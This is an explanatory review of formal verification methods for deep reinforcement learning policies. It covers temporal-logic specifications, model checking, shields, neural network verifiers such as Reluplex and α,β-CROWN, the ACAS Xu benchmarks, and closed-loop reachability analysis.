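# Formal Verification and Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Systems, from One Agent to Many

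## What does it mean to prove that a learned agent is safe?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make decisions by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a numerical reward. Over many rounds, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Deep reinforcement learning does this with neural networks. Formal verification, which comes from a different part of computer science, is the practice of proving mathematically that a circuit, program or controller meets a stated requirement. Since the late 2010s, researchers have tried to combine the two, mostly because they hope to use learned controllers in driving, air traffic control, power grids and medical treatment, where good average performance does not make up for a serious failure.

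Testing takes less effort than formal verification. However, as Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, trials alone cannot rule out rare failures. For example, a controller that crashes once in 10,000 runs has about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 test runs without a crash. A learned controller's actions also determine what situations it meets next, so small errors can compound over a long run even when each decision seems fine on its own.

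### The agent and its environment

The usual model of an agent's environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩. S is the set of states the environment can be in, and A is the set of actions open to the agent. P gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. R is the reward function, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

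The conference tutorial *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) illustrates this with a small version of the game Pac-Man. The state consists of the positions and directions of Pac-Man, a ghost and a piece of food. The five actions are up, down, left, right and continue. The agent gets a reward of 100 for picking up the food and −1 for any other step. This reward has no term for the ghost, and the tutorial states the requirement to avoid it separately.

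A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. It can be deterministic, with one fixed action for each state, or assign probabilities to several actions. Training aims to find a policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

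Older methods found such a policy with a table. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps one number Q(s, a) for every pair of state and action, as an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After each step, which brings a reward r and a new state s′, the algorithm corrects the entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α is a learning rate, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. After training, the policy is to take the action with the highest number in the current state's row.

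The table is often too large to store. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) gives the number of states in the board game Go as about 10¹⁷⁰, compared with some 10⁸² atoms in the observable universe. Most robots have continuous states, which no finite table can list. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes a state as input and outputs an estimate for every action. Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps so that its estimates satisfy the same correction rule. Because nearby inputs tend to produce similar outputs, the network can also give estimates for states the agent has never visited.

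Using a network instead of a table makes safety harder to check. A patient inspector could read a table row by row and look for a bad action, but a network has no rows to read. There is also no reference function to compare the network with, because people train networks precisely when they cannot write down the right function. As Landers and Doryab note, they can still write down a property that the network ought to have. Formal verification can then check whether the network has that property.

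### A model, a specification and a proof procedure

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes splitting the task of building AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees into a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The guarantee is a proof, or some comparable assurance, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. This split fits older verification work just as well.

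The classical model is a transition system, which consists of a set of states, some of them initial, and the moves that each action permits. A labelling function assigns to each state the simple facts that are true there, such as "the ghost and Pac-Man are in the same place". A labelled MDP is the probabilistic counterpart of this model. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) defines a system's behaviour as the sequences of states it can run through. A requirement then sorts these sequences into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

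Much of the work on learned agents concerns safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Formally, a property is a safety property if every sequence that violates it has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation could satisfy the property. For example, "Pac-Man never meets the ghost" is a safety property, because once he has met the ghost, nothing he does later undoes it. A liveness property instead requires that something good eventually happens, such as "Pac-Man eventually gets the food." No finite stretch of play can refute this, since he might always get the food on the next move. The difference matters in practice because a device that watches the agent can catch a safety violation at a definite moment.

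Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for requirements on sequences of states. To the ordinary connectives "and", "or" and "not" it adds operators for time: G for always, F for eventually, X for next and U for until. The ghost requirement reads

G ¬ghost

that is, at every moment, not ghost. A sequence of states either satisfies this or it doesn't.

In an environment with chance in it, a requirement of that sort may be more than any agent can deliver, and people ask for a small probability of failure instead. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) can express this. El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León (2021), in *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors*, train agents to collect flags in a building with surveillance cameras, and one of their constraints is

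P<0.15 (F captured)

which means that the probability of the agent's ever being captured is below 0.15. The formula is about all the ways a run might turn out, weighted by their chances, where the LTL formula above is about a single run.

The most popular approach in safe reinforcement learning, the constrained MDP, uses no logic. The designer attaches a cost to every collision and requires the expected total to stay under a limit. Goodall and colleagues criticise this approach for two reasons. A limit on expected cost constrains only the average, so single runs can still go badly. And if the cost is discounted, a policy can lower it by postponing the harm. With a discount factor of 0.9, a collision on the fiftieth step adds only about half a per cent as much to the total as an immediate one. The logical formula G ¬ghost has neither problem.

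Proving a requirement also takes a proof procedure. The best known is model checking, which checks algorithmically whether every behaviour of a formal model meets the requirement. For a safety property, it works roughly as follows. The checker translates the formula into a small automaton, called a monitor, that reads the state labels in sequence. For G ¬ghost, the monitor has two positions, "fine so far" and "violated", and switches permanently to the second when the label "ghost" appears. The checker then pairs every state of the model with every position of the monitor and determines whether any run from the start can reach a pair marked "violated". In an MDP, it computes the probability of reaching such a pair. When the requirement fails in a transition system, the checker can return a counterexample, a concrete run that ends in the violation, which engineers often find as useful as a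 proof.

Exhaustive exploration requires a finite model. For continuous states, a common kind of proof uses an inductive invariant. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) defines this as a set of states that contains every initial state, contains no unsafe state, and cannot be left in any step. If such a set exists, the system starts and stays inside it, so it can never become unsafe. The verifier can therefore prove safety for runs of any length without following any of them to the end, but it first needs such a set, and finding one is the hard part.

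### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never certifies an unsafe system as safe, and complete if it always returns an answer, given enough time.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that answered "don't know" to every question would be sound. Tools that are sound but not complete give that answer when their calculations are too coarse. Suppose a tool tracks each quantity only as a range and has to bound x − x for x between 0 and 1. The true answer is 0, but a tool that treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated gets a range from −1 to 1, so it cannot confirm that the result stays below 0.5. Because the range contains every value that can occur, along with many that can't, a "safe" from such a tool can be trusted, but a "don't know" gives no information about whether the system is safe. Landers and Doryab describe the same weakness in verifiers that push ranges through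 a neural network layer by layer. In their classification of current tools, Marzari and colleagues mark the solver Marabou as both sound and complete, and the tools nnenum and PyRAT as sound only.

Falsification, a directed search for a failing run, provides less assurance than both. Any failure it finds is real, but if it finds none, the system may still have failures that the search missed. Manganaris and colleagues therefore place it among the methods with weaker guarantees than verification proper.

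### A robot that takes two steps

In a small example, the model describes a robot that has to cross a room in two steps and chooses to move fast or slowly at each step. A fast step causes a collision with probability 0.1 and a slow step with probability 0.02, and a collision ends the run. The specification, P<0.15 (F collision), requires the probability that the robot ever collides to be below 0.15.

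The proof for each plan here is one line of arithmetic. The robot gets across safely only if it survives both steps, so the collision probability is 1 minus the product of the two survival probabilities.

| Plan | Calculation | Collision probability | Below 0.15? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, fast | 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.19 | No |
| Fast, slow | 1 − 0.9 × 0.98 | 0.118 | Yes |
| Slow, fast | 1 − 0.98 × 0.9 | 0.118 | Yes |
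| Slow, slow | 1 − 0.98 × 0.98 | 0.0396 | Yes |

An agent rewarded only for speed would learn to go fast twice, which is the only plan that fails the requirement. The requirement allows one fast step, and somewhat more if the agent may randomise. If the robot goes fast first and, having survived, goes fast again with probability q, the total risk is 0.118 + 0.072q, so any q below about 0.44 still passes.

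The stricter requirement G ¬collision, with no probability attached, fails for all four plans because even a slow step carries some risk. Goodall and colleagues treat the strict and probabilistic requirements as two settings of one problem, in which the goal is to maximise reward while keeping the probability of a safe run at or above 1 − ε. They call safety hard, or almost sure, when ε is zero, and probabilistic with a bounded risk when ε is above zero. In a world like the robot's, no policy meets the hard requirement.

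### Before, during and after learning

In the cases so far, the plans already existed and could be listed. With a learning agent, it also matters when the proof is done, and there are three possible times.

Verification can come before learning and limit what the agent may learn. In the example, a designer computes the table above, strikes out the plan with two fast steps, and lets the agent learn from experience which of the remaining three is best. El Mqirmi and colleagues begin this way. They generate candidate plans in a simplified model, check them with the model checker Storm, and then let the agents learn only behaviour that fits a plan that passed.

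Verification can also work during learning, through a component called a shield that blocks actions as the agent proposes them. In the robot example, after a fast first step without a collision, the remaining risk of a second fast step is only 0.1, which is below the limit of 0.15. A shield based only on future risk would allow that step, even though the fast-fast plan has a risk of 0.19 counted from the start. The shield therefore has to account for the risk the robot has already run, so the state it uses must include the speed of the first step.

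One approach is to verify the finished policy after learning. The survey by Marzari and colleagues is entirely about this setting. The approach is convenient because it leaves the training algorithm unchanged. But if the policy fails verification, the engineer has a counterexample and a policy that needs repair or retraining, and the method has not protected the robot while it was learning. El Mqirmi and colleagues make this objection to an earlier method that verifies a learned policy and then repairs it.

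The importance of the objection depends on where the agent trains. Collisions in a simulator waste computing time, but a robot that learns on a factory floor can hurt someone on its first day, so a certificate issued after training comes too late. Researchers also combine the methods. El Mqirmi and colleagues check a plan beforehand, then use a shield to hold their agents to it. Anderson and colleagues repeatedly call a verifier inside the training loop of their method, REVEL, and aim to make every intermediate policy safe as well as the final one.

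### What every proof takes for granted

All of these proofs show that the specification holds if the model is right. The robot's plan of a fast step followed by a slow one met the requirement with a collision probability of 0.118. Suppose the floor is more slippery than the engineers believed, and a fast step really causes a collision with probability 0.14. The same plan then has a collision probability of 0.157 and violates the requirement, as it would for any fast-step risk above about 0.133. The proof would still be correct for the model, but the model would not match the real floor.

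Risk also grows with the number of steps. Two slow steps are very safe, but eight in a row bring the total risk to 0.149, and a ninth takes it over the limit. A certificate for a short crossing therefore does not apply to a long corridor.

One way to require less of the model is to replace exact probabilities with worst-case bounds. In REVEL, the verifier uses a function that returns a set of possible next states for each state and action. The proof holds as long as this set contains every state the real environment could produce, even if the set is far too large. Anderson and colleagues still had to construct these bounds by hand for each of their ten test problems, and they list the fixed model as a limitation. Goodall and colleagues tie the strength of a shield's guarantee to what its designer knows. Exact knowledge of the dynamics relevant to safety can support hard guarantees, and a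 conservative simplification supports worst-case ones. If the agent has to estimate the probabilities from data, the guarantee either holds with high confidence or rests on calibration against experience.

The specification can be wrong in a different way, because it can only be checked against what people meant. Suppose the label "collision" in the robot's model comes from a contact sensor on the front bumper. A robot that reverses into a bystander then satisfies the requirement. Anderson and colleagues, who present a verifier themselves, warn that a user who describes the environment or the safety property inadequately may believe a system is guaranteed safe when it is not. They add that since correct specifications are known to be hard to write, inexpert users may feel "an unwarranted sense of security". A certificate can encourage people to stop checking a controller that they would otherwise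 treat as untested.

A claim that a learned agent is "proved safe" is incomplete unless it states the model and the property. Readers comparing two guarantees need to compare their models and properties first. Marzari and colleagues similarly advise interpreting a guarantee by finding out which aspects of the real interaction between policy and environment the method preserves and which it abstracts away.

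### More than one agent

An MDP models a single decision-maker. The standard model for several is the Markov game, which El Mqirmi and colleagues define as a tuple ⟨S, A₁, …, Aₙ, P, R₁, …, Rₙ, γ⟩. Each of the n agents has its own set of actions and its own reward function. The agents choose their actions at the same time, and these choices together form a joint action. For example, two robots that can each go fast or slowly have four joint actions. P gives the probability of the next state given the current state and the joint action. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is reinforcement learning in a Markov game. El Mqirmi and colleagues study fully cooperative games, in which all agents have the same reward function.

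A joint policy is the list of all the agents' policies. Once it is fixed, the system is a random process over states, so PCTL formulas still apply. They can also set different limits for different agents. In the flag-collecting task, one constraint keeps agent 1's probability of capture below 0.15 but allows agents 2 and 3 a probability of up to 0.3 each, because some robots may be worth more than others.

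The definition of a Markov game does not specify what each agent observes. A central controller could observe the whole state and assign each agent its part of the joint action. Under decentralised execution, there is no such controller at run time, and each agent acts on its own observation. A delivery robot, for example, acts on what its own sensors detect. The agents may still have trained together, using information that none of them will have at run time.

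## Can a trained network be proved safe one decision at a time?

A single decision is the simplest thing to verify about a trained policy. Suppose a delivery robot has an obstacle straight ahead. Its policy network turns the sensor readings into three scores, for going forward, left and right, and the robot takes the action with the highest score. To be safe, the network must never give forward the highest score here, even when the readings are slightly off.

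This problem is defined by the network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs. In the example, X contains every reading within the sensor's margin of error, and Y contains every triple of scores in which forward is highest. The network violates the requirement if f(x) is in Y for some x in X, and any such x is called a counterexample. If there are none, the decision is safe throughout X. Marzari and colleagues call this step-wise verification. It needs no model of the environment, but without one it cannot show whether a series of decisions keeps the robot safe.

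The difficulty comes from the network's units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer and then applies a non-linear function, very often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), relu(x) = max(0, x). A ReLU is active when its input is positive and passes that input on unchanged; otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. If an engineer knew which units were active, the network would reduce to a linear function, and checking X against Y would be routine. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

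### Searching for a violating input

One way to avoid listing the combinations is to treat verification as constraint solving. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) writes the network as a set of equations and adds X and Y as inequalities, so any solution is a counterexample. Its algorithm, also called Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints. It gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and lets the pair temporarily violate the ReLU function during the search.

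Katz and colleagues illustrate this on a network with one input x, two hidden units that compute relu(x) and relu(−x), and an output that is their sum. They ask whether an x between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1.

1. The solver starts with every variable at 0. The network's output is too low, so the solver raises it to 0.5.
2. The sum no longer adds up, so the solver raises the first unit's output to 0.5.
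3. That unit now has input 0 and output 0.5, which breaks the ReLU rule. The solver raises the unit's input to 0.5 as well.
4. This forces x to 0.5 and the second unit's input to −0.5. The second unit's output is already 0, as it should be, so all the constraints hold and x = 0.5 is a solution.

The solver never had to split the problem on whether a unit was active, which it does only when repairs keep failing. Katz and colleagues set the limit at five repairs per unit, after which the solver treats "active" and "inactive" as separate subproblems. If every subproblem ends in a contradiction, no violating input exists and the proof is complete. They found that splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the state of the rest.

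On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Among the general-purpose solvers, Z3 answered none and the commercial optimiser Gurobi answered three. Marabou, a later solver, extends Reluplex.

### Bounding all the outputs at once

Bound propagation takes the opposite approach. Instead of looking for one bad input, it pushes the whole set X through the network layer by layer and computes a set R that is certain to contain every possible output. R is usually too large, and this determines how to read the result:

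- If R and Y have no point in common, the decision is safe for every input in X.
- If R lies entirely inside Y, every input in X leads to an unsafe output.
- If R overlaps Y only in part, the result is undecided.

Suppose two units both compute relu(x) for x between 0 and 1, and the network's output is their difference. The true output is always 0. The output must stay below 0.6, so Y is everything from 0.6 up. Interval arithmetic treats the two units as unrelated, as in the earlier x − x example, so it gives the output a range of −1 to 1, which overlaps Y.

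Splitting the input range once solves this. For x between 0 and 0.5, both units lie between 0 and 0.5, so their difference is at most 0.5. For x between 0.5 and 1, both lie between 0.5 and 1, and the difference is again at most 0.5. The difference stays below 0.6 in both halves, which proves the requirement for the full range. Verifiers automate this with branch and bound, which computes bounds, splits any undecided region, and repeats.

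Better bounds reduce the number of splits. The verifier α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN) bounds each unit by straight lines instead of fixed numbers, so it can keep track of how units depend on the same input. Let x now range from −1 to 1 in the example. On this range, relu(x) lies below the line (x + 1)/2 and above the line αx, for any slope α between 0 and 1. Subtracting the lower line from the upper one bounds the difference of the two units by

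0.5 + (0.5 − α)x

With α at 0 or 1, this can reach 1, which is no better than intervals, but with α at 0.5 it is 0.5 everywhere, which proves the requirement without a split. The α in the tool's name refers to choosing such slopes automatically by gradient ascent, and the β refers to feeding the assumption behind each split, such as "this unit is active", back into the bounds. In a description reproduced in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the developers stress that these calculations run efficiently on graphics processors. This is a large part of the method's advantage, since a graphics processor can bound many subproblems at once.

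### Why no method is always fast

Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete. They did this by showing that a ReLU network can encode any puzzle of a type called 3-SAT. Such a puzzle is a list of clauses like "a or b or c", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression

1 − relu(1 − (a + b + c))

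equals 1 when at least one of the three is true and 0 when none is. Adding up the results for n clauses gives n exactly when the choice solves the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle. Nobody knows an algorithm that is, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

This describes the worst case. In practice, it means nobody can promise in advance how long a query will take, and a verifier that is complete in theory may run out of time. The running time depends on the query as well as the network. In one test, Katz and colleagues checked whether small changes to a fixed input could alter the network's decision. Ruling this out took 6 seconds when each input value could change by up to 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025, and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) at 0.1.

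A counterexample is also easier to check than a verdict of "safe". Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it once, but there is no such quick test for a "safe" verdict, so its users have to trust the verifier.

### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, an airborne collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers computed the advisories by solving a version of the MDP in which the agent has only imperfect measurements of the state. They stored the results in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. The networks are policies, but they learned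 by imitating the table rather than by trial and error.

Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. It has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It outputs five scores, one for each possible advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

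Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. In property 3, for example, X describes an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching, with both aircraft flying at more than 950 feet per second. Y contains all outputs in which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score.

| Property | Networks checked | Result in 2017 | Time on solved cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays under a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
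| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 8 hours |
| 4. Intruder ahead, flying away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 3 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | None |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

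They proved the other four properties on one network each, in between 5 and 50 hours.

The two kinds of violation had different causes. For property 2, Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour was later judged acceptable. The networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory, so they may recommend a turn even when the intruder is far away. The failed proof thus revealed a fault in the specification. For property 8, the counterexample was a real error, an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of the discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

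The proofs have two limits. First, they cover the advisory at a single moment, and Katz and colleagues left open whether aircraft that follow the advisories actually stay apart. Second, the mathematical procedure is sound, but the program that carried it out used rounded arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. The program measured the accumulated error at regular intervals and rebuilt its equations whenever the error passed one millionth. Katz and colleagues say this raises confidence but does not guarantee soundness.

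### Where the solvers stand now

ACAS Xu is now one of the easier benchmarks in VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition. The 2026 version has 186 queries, with properties 1 to 4 applied to all 45 networks, and allows 116 seconds for each query. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, solved all of them, including the property 7 query that Reluplex had failed to solve. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. Newer hardware accounts for some of the speed-up, but the results do not show how much.

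One entrant, SuperSimple, is a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without splitting. It solved 92 of the 186 queries, so about half of a benchmark that once took days can now be solved without branch and bound.

α,β-CROWN took first place in the competition's main track, solving 3,164 of 3,373 queries. It had also taken first place in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Marabou did not enter in either year, so these rankings can't be used to compare it directly with α,β-CROWN.

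Large image classifiers remain difficult to verify. On one new benchmark, the top tool, α,β-CROWN, solved only 63.3% of the queries, even though the networks had been trained with methods meant to make them easier to certify. The benchmark's designer deliberately chose hard cases, including 18 of the 60 that α,β-CROWN had already failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. The difficulty of verifying a learned policy therefore depends heavily on the network's input. Marzari and colleagues compared tools on small policies for standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and found that bound propagation scaled better than exact solvers as the number of queries grew. A policy that takes camera images as input is more like the image classifiers.

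The competition also checks the verifiers themselves. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. Marzari and colleagues classify NeuralSAT as sound and complete, and its algorithm may well be, but the implementation can still have bugs. The counts could be too low, because the organisers usually don't know the true answer and notice a false "safe" only if another tool finds a counterexample.

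The question of trust is more pressing for Vibecheck, the runner-up, which its developers at Stony Brook University produced in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and describe as "vibe-coded". The organisers recorded no incorrect results for it, which is good evidence that it is reliable, but only on the competition's queries. As a long-term goal, Ladner and colleagues propose requiring every "safe" verdict to come with a proof that can be checked independently. This would be a better safeguard because users would not have to trust the verifier's code.

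### Finding all the unsafe inputs

A counterexample shows that a policy can fail, but it gives no idea whether the failure is confined to a tiny corner of X or covers half of it. Enumeration addresses this by computing the full set of unsafe inputs,

Γ = { x in X : f(x) is in Y }

Suppose a network computes relu(x) on inputs from −1 to 1, and outputs above 0.6 count as unsafe. Then Γ is the interval from 0.6 to 1, a fifth of the input range. An engineer could collect more training data in that interval or build a safeguard that takes over there.

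For a real policy, Γ can break up into a huge number of small pieces. Computing it exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as a class of counting problems thought to be harder than NP-complete ones. Approximate methods therefore find only part of Γ, and the share they find is called their coverage. In the small example, a method that reported only the stretch from 0.65 to 1 would have a coverage of 87.5%.

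Marzari and colleagues collect results for one exact method and three approximate ones. VCAS is an aircraft collision-avoidance task with vertical advisories, and in Dubin's rejoin, one aircraft has to rejoin another in formation.

| Task | Method | Coverage | Error | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact enumeration | 100% | 0% | 6,352 |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 |
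| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| Dubin's rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 |
| Dubin's rejoin | ε-ProVe | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260 |
| Dubin's rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 |

On VCAS, PREMAP was about 500 times faster than exact enumeration, but it left out 9.2% of the unsafe region. That is acceptable for deciding where to retrain, but not for treating everything outside the reported region as safe, which requires an approximation that contains the whole unsafe region. INVPROP, another tool in the survey, computes such outer bounds, although Marzari and colleagues say that it scales poorly to large policies. ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe gain their speed by replacing certainty with probabilistic guarantees. Both tools and the comparison come from Marzari's group, so independent timings would be useful.

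Even an exact Γ measures only how much of X is unsafe, not the probability of an accident, because a policy might almost never enter a large unsafe region or might steer straight into a small one.

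## Can the policy and its environment be checked together over time?

A controller can be very reliable at each step and still be likely to make an unsafe choice over many steps. If the probability of an unsafe choice is 0.1% at each step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 1,000 in under two minutes.

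Each action affects which states the policy meets next, so a proof about behaviour over time has to cover the closed loop, meaning the policy and its environment together.

### Building only the states the policy can reach

Fixing a policy removes all the choices from an MDP. What remains is a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state with set probabilities. The probability of moving from s to s′ in this induced chain is

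P(s → s′) = Σ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

where the sum runs over the actions a, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses a in state s. Suppose the robot that crosses a room in two steps goes fast with probability 0.3 each time. Its collision risk per step is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.044. Over both steps the risk is about 0.086, which is below the limit of 0.15.

Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, present a tool that builds such chains for trained networks and passes them to the model checker Storm. It works as follows:

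1. The tool starts in the initial state and asks the network for its action there.
2. It looks up in the MDP where that action can lead, and adds those states with their probabilities.
3. It repeats this for every new state until no more appear.
4. Storm computes the probability of the PCTL formula on the finished chain.

The network only answers queries, so its number of layers and units has no effect on the size of the chain. This is a real advantage over the solvers for single decisions, which have to reason about every unit. The environment must have finitely many states, however, and their number soon becomes the limit. Gross and colleagues ran these tests on a laptop with 8 GB of memory:

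| Task | States in the MDP | States in the chain | Building (seconds) | Checking (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi with limited fuel | 8,576 | 252 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Crazy Climber (simplified video game) | 57,344 | 8,193 | 175 | 0 |
| Avoiding two obstacles, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 3,106 | 226 |
| Avoiding two obstacles, 11 × 11 grid | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 3,909 | 314 |
| Avoiding two obstacles, 12 × 12 grid | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 6,619 | Failed |

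The taxi's policy reaches only 3% of the states, and Storm verified that the taxi never runs out of fuel and always finishes its two jobs. On the obstacle grids, the policy rules out almost no states. The chain for the 10 × 10 grid has 100³ (1 million) states, which is the number of ways to place an agent and two obstacles on 100 squares. But the policy leaves only one action per state, which cuts the transitions from 119 million to 29 million. Storm could therefore check the chain, although it had run out of memory on the full MDP. A 20 × 20 grid would have 64 million placements.

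The same procedure can measure how much a policy relies on one of its inputs. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies it to a medical benchmark by removing inputs from a treatment policy and recomputing the patient's probability of survival in the model. The paper identifies the input whose removal lowers that probability the most.

Many learning algorithms produce stochastic policies, which choose among several actions at random. COOL-MC originally handled these by following only the most probable action in each state. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) shows that this can be misleading. In Crazy Climber, where a player climbs a wall under falling objects, the original method gave a collision probability of 0, but including every action the policy might take gave a probability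 of 1. The property being checked has no time limit, so a small risk that keeps recurring ends in a collision almost surely. The full check took 1,313 seconds, compared with 146 for the original method. Both methods gave 0.84 on an obstacle-avoidance task, so the original method is sometimes right, but confirming this requires the full check.

The full check still requires a policy without memory and a finite set of states and actions. The COOL-MC experiments in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) have the same limits and also return to deterministic policies.

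### Requirements that depend on the past

The PCTL formulas in these tests concern whether a run reaches certain states, in some cases while avoiding others, and Storm can check them directly on the chain. An LTL formula may also depend on what happened earlier in the run, so the checker has to pair each state of the chain with a state of the monitor automaton.

Pairing the chain with a monitor for "never collide" at most doubles the number of states. If a robot must instead visit ten rooms in any order without colliding, the monitor has to track which rooms it has visited. That takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 positions, plus one for a collision. Pairing this monitor with a chain of a million states gives up to about a billion combinations. A checker can leave out pairs that no run reaches, but each additional room can still double the total.

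Marzari and colleagues warn that the combined model can be exponentially larger than the original, which makes formal verification infeasible for large systems or long horizons. Expressing a requirement as plain avoidance, or moving part of it into a separate check, may save more computing time than using a faster model checker.

### Following a whole set of states

Most robots have continuous positions and speeds, so their states do not form a finite chain. Reachability analysis follows a set of states instead. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, use the term neural feedback loop for a physical system under the control of a neural network. If f gives the next state, the set of states reachable after t + 1 steps is

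Rₜ₊₁ = { f(x, π(x)) : x in Rₜ }

starting from a set R₀ of possible initial states. Computing these sets exactly is usually intractable, so a tool computes larger sets that certainly contain them. As with bound propagation for a single decision, safety within the horizon is proved if none of the larger sets touches an unsafe region, while a partial overlap leaves the result undecided.

A small example shows how the excess builds up. A robot starts at a position x between −1 and 1 and moves by u at each step, so x′ = x + u. Its network computes

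u = −0.5 relu(x) + 0.5 relu(−x)

which equals −0.5x, so every step halves the robot's distance from 0. Interval arithmetic treats x and u as unrelated. It adds a position of up to 1 to a movement of up to 0.5 and concludes that the robot may be 1.5 away after one step. Linear bounds keep the connection between x and u. With a slope of 0.5 for each unit's lower bound, they place u within 0.25 of −0.5x, which gives a distance of at most 0.75.

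| Steps | True greatest distance | Linear bounds | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.24 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.056 | 57.7 |

With a wall at distance 2, intervals fail to prove safety from the second step on, although the robot is heading away from the wall. Even the linear bounds are 58 times too wide after ten steps, because each step starts from a set that is already too large and adds more overestimation. A slope of 1 would make the linear bounds exact here, but a slope that does this rarely exists for a network with hundreds of units and several state variables.

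The linear bounds, however, prove safety beyond ten steps. After one step, every position lies within 0.75 of the centre, which is inside the initial range of −1 to 1. That range is therefore an inductive invariant, and the robot never leaves it. Gross and Spieker credit Bacci and colleagues (2021) with the first technique for checking that a neural policy keeps a dynamical system in a safe region for unlimited time.

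The environment can add excess to the computed set even when the tool computes the network's output exactly. Suppose the system rotates its state by 45 degrees at each step, and the tool describes every set by an upright square. The smallest upright square that contains a tilted one has sides about 41% longer, so after ten steps the description is 32 times too wide, although the true set has not grown. Manganaris and colleagues identify this wrapping effect as the reason errors compounded so fast when researchers directly joined a network verifier to a tool for physical systems.

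Everett and colleagues reduce the excess by splitting the initial set into smaller pieces and keeping linear relations between observation and control. Their bounds had a fifth of the excess of the previous best method and took 1/150 of the time to compute. The method assumes that the dynamics are known and either linear or polynomial, and that sensor and process noise stay within known limits.

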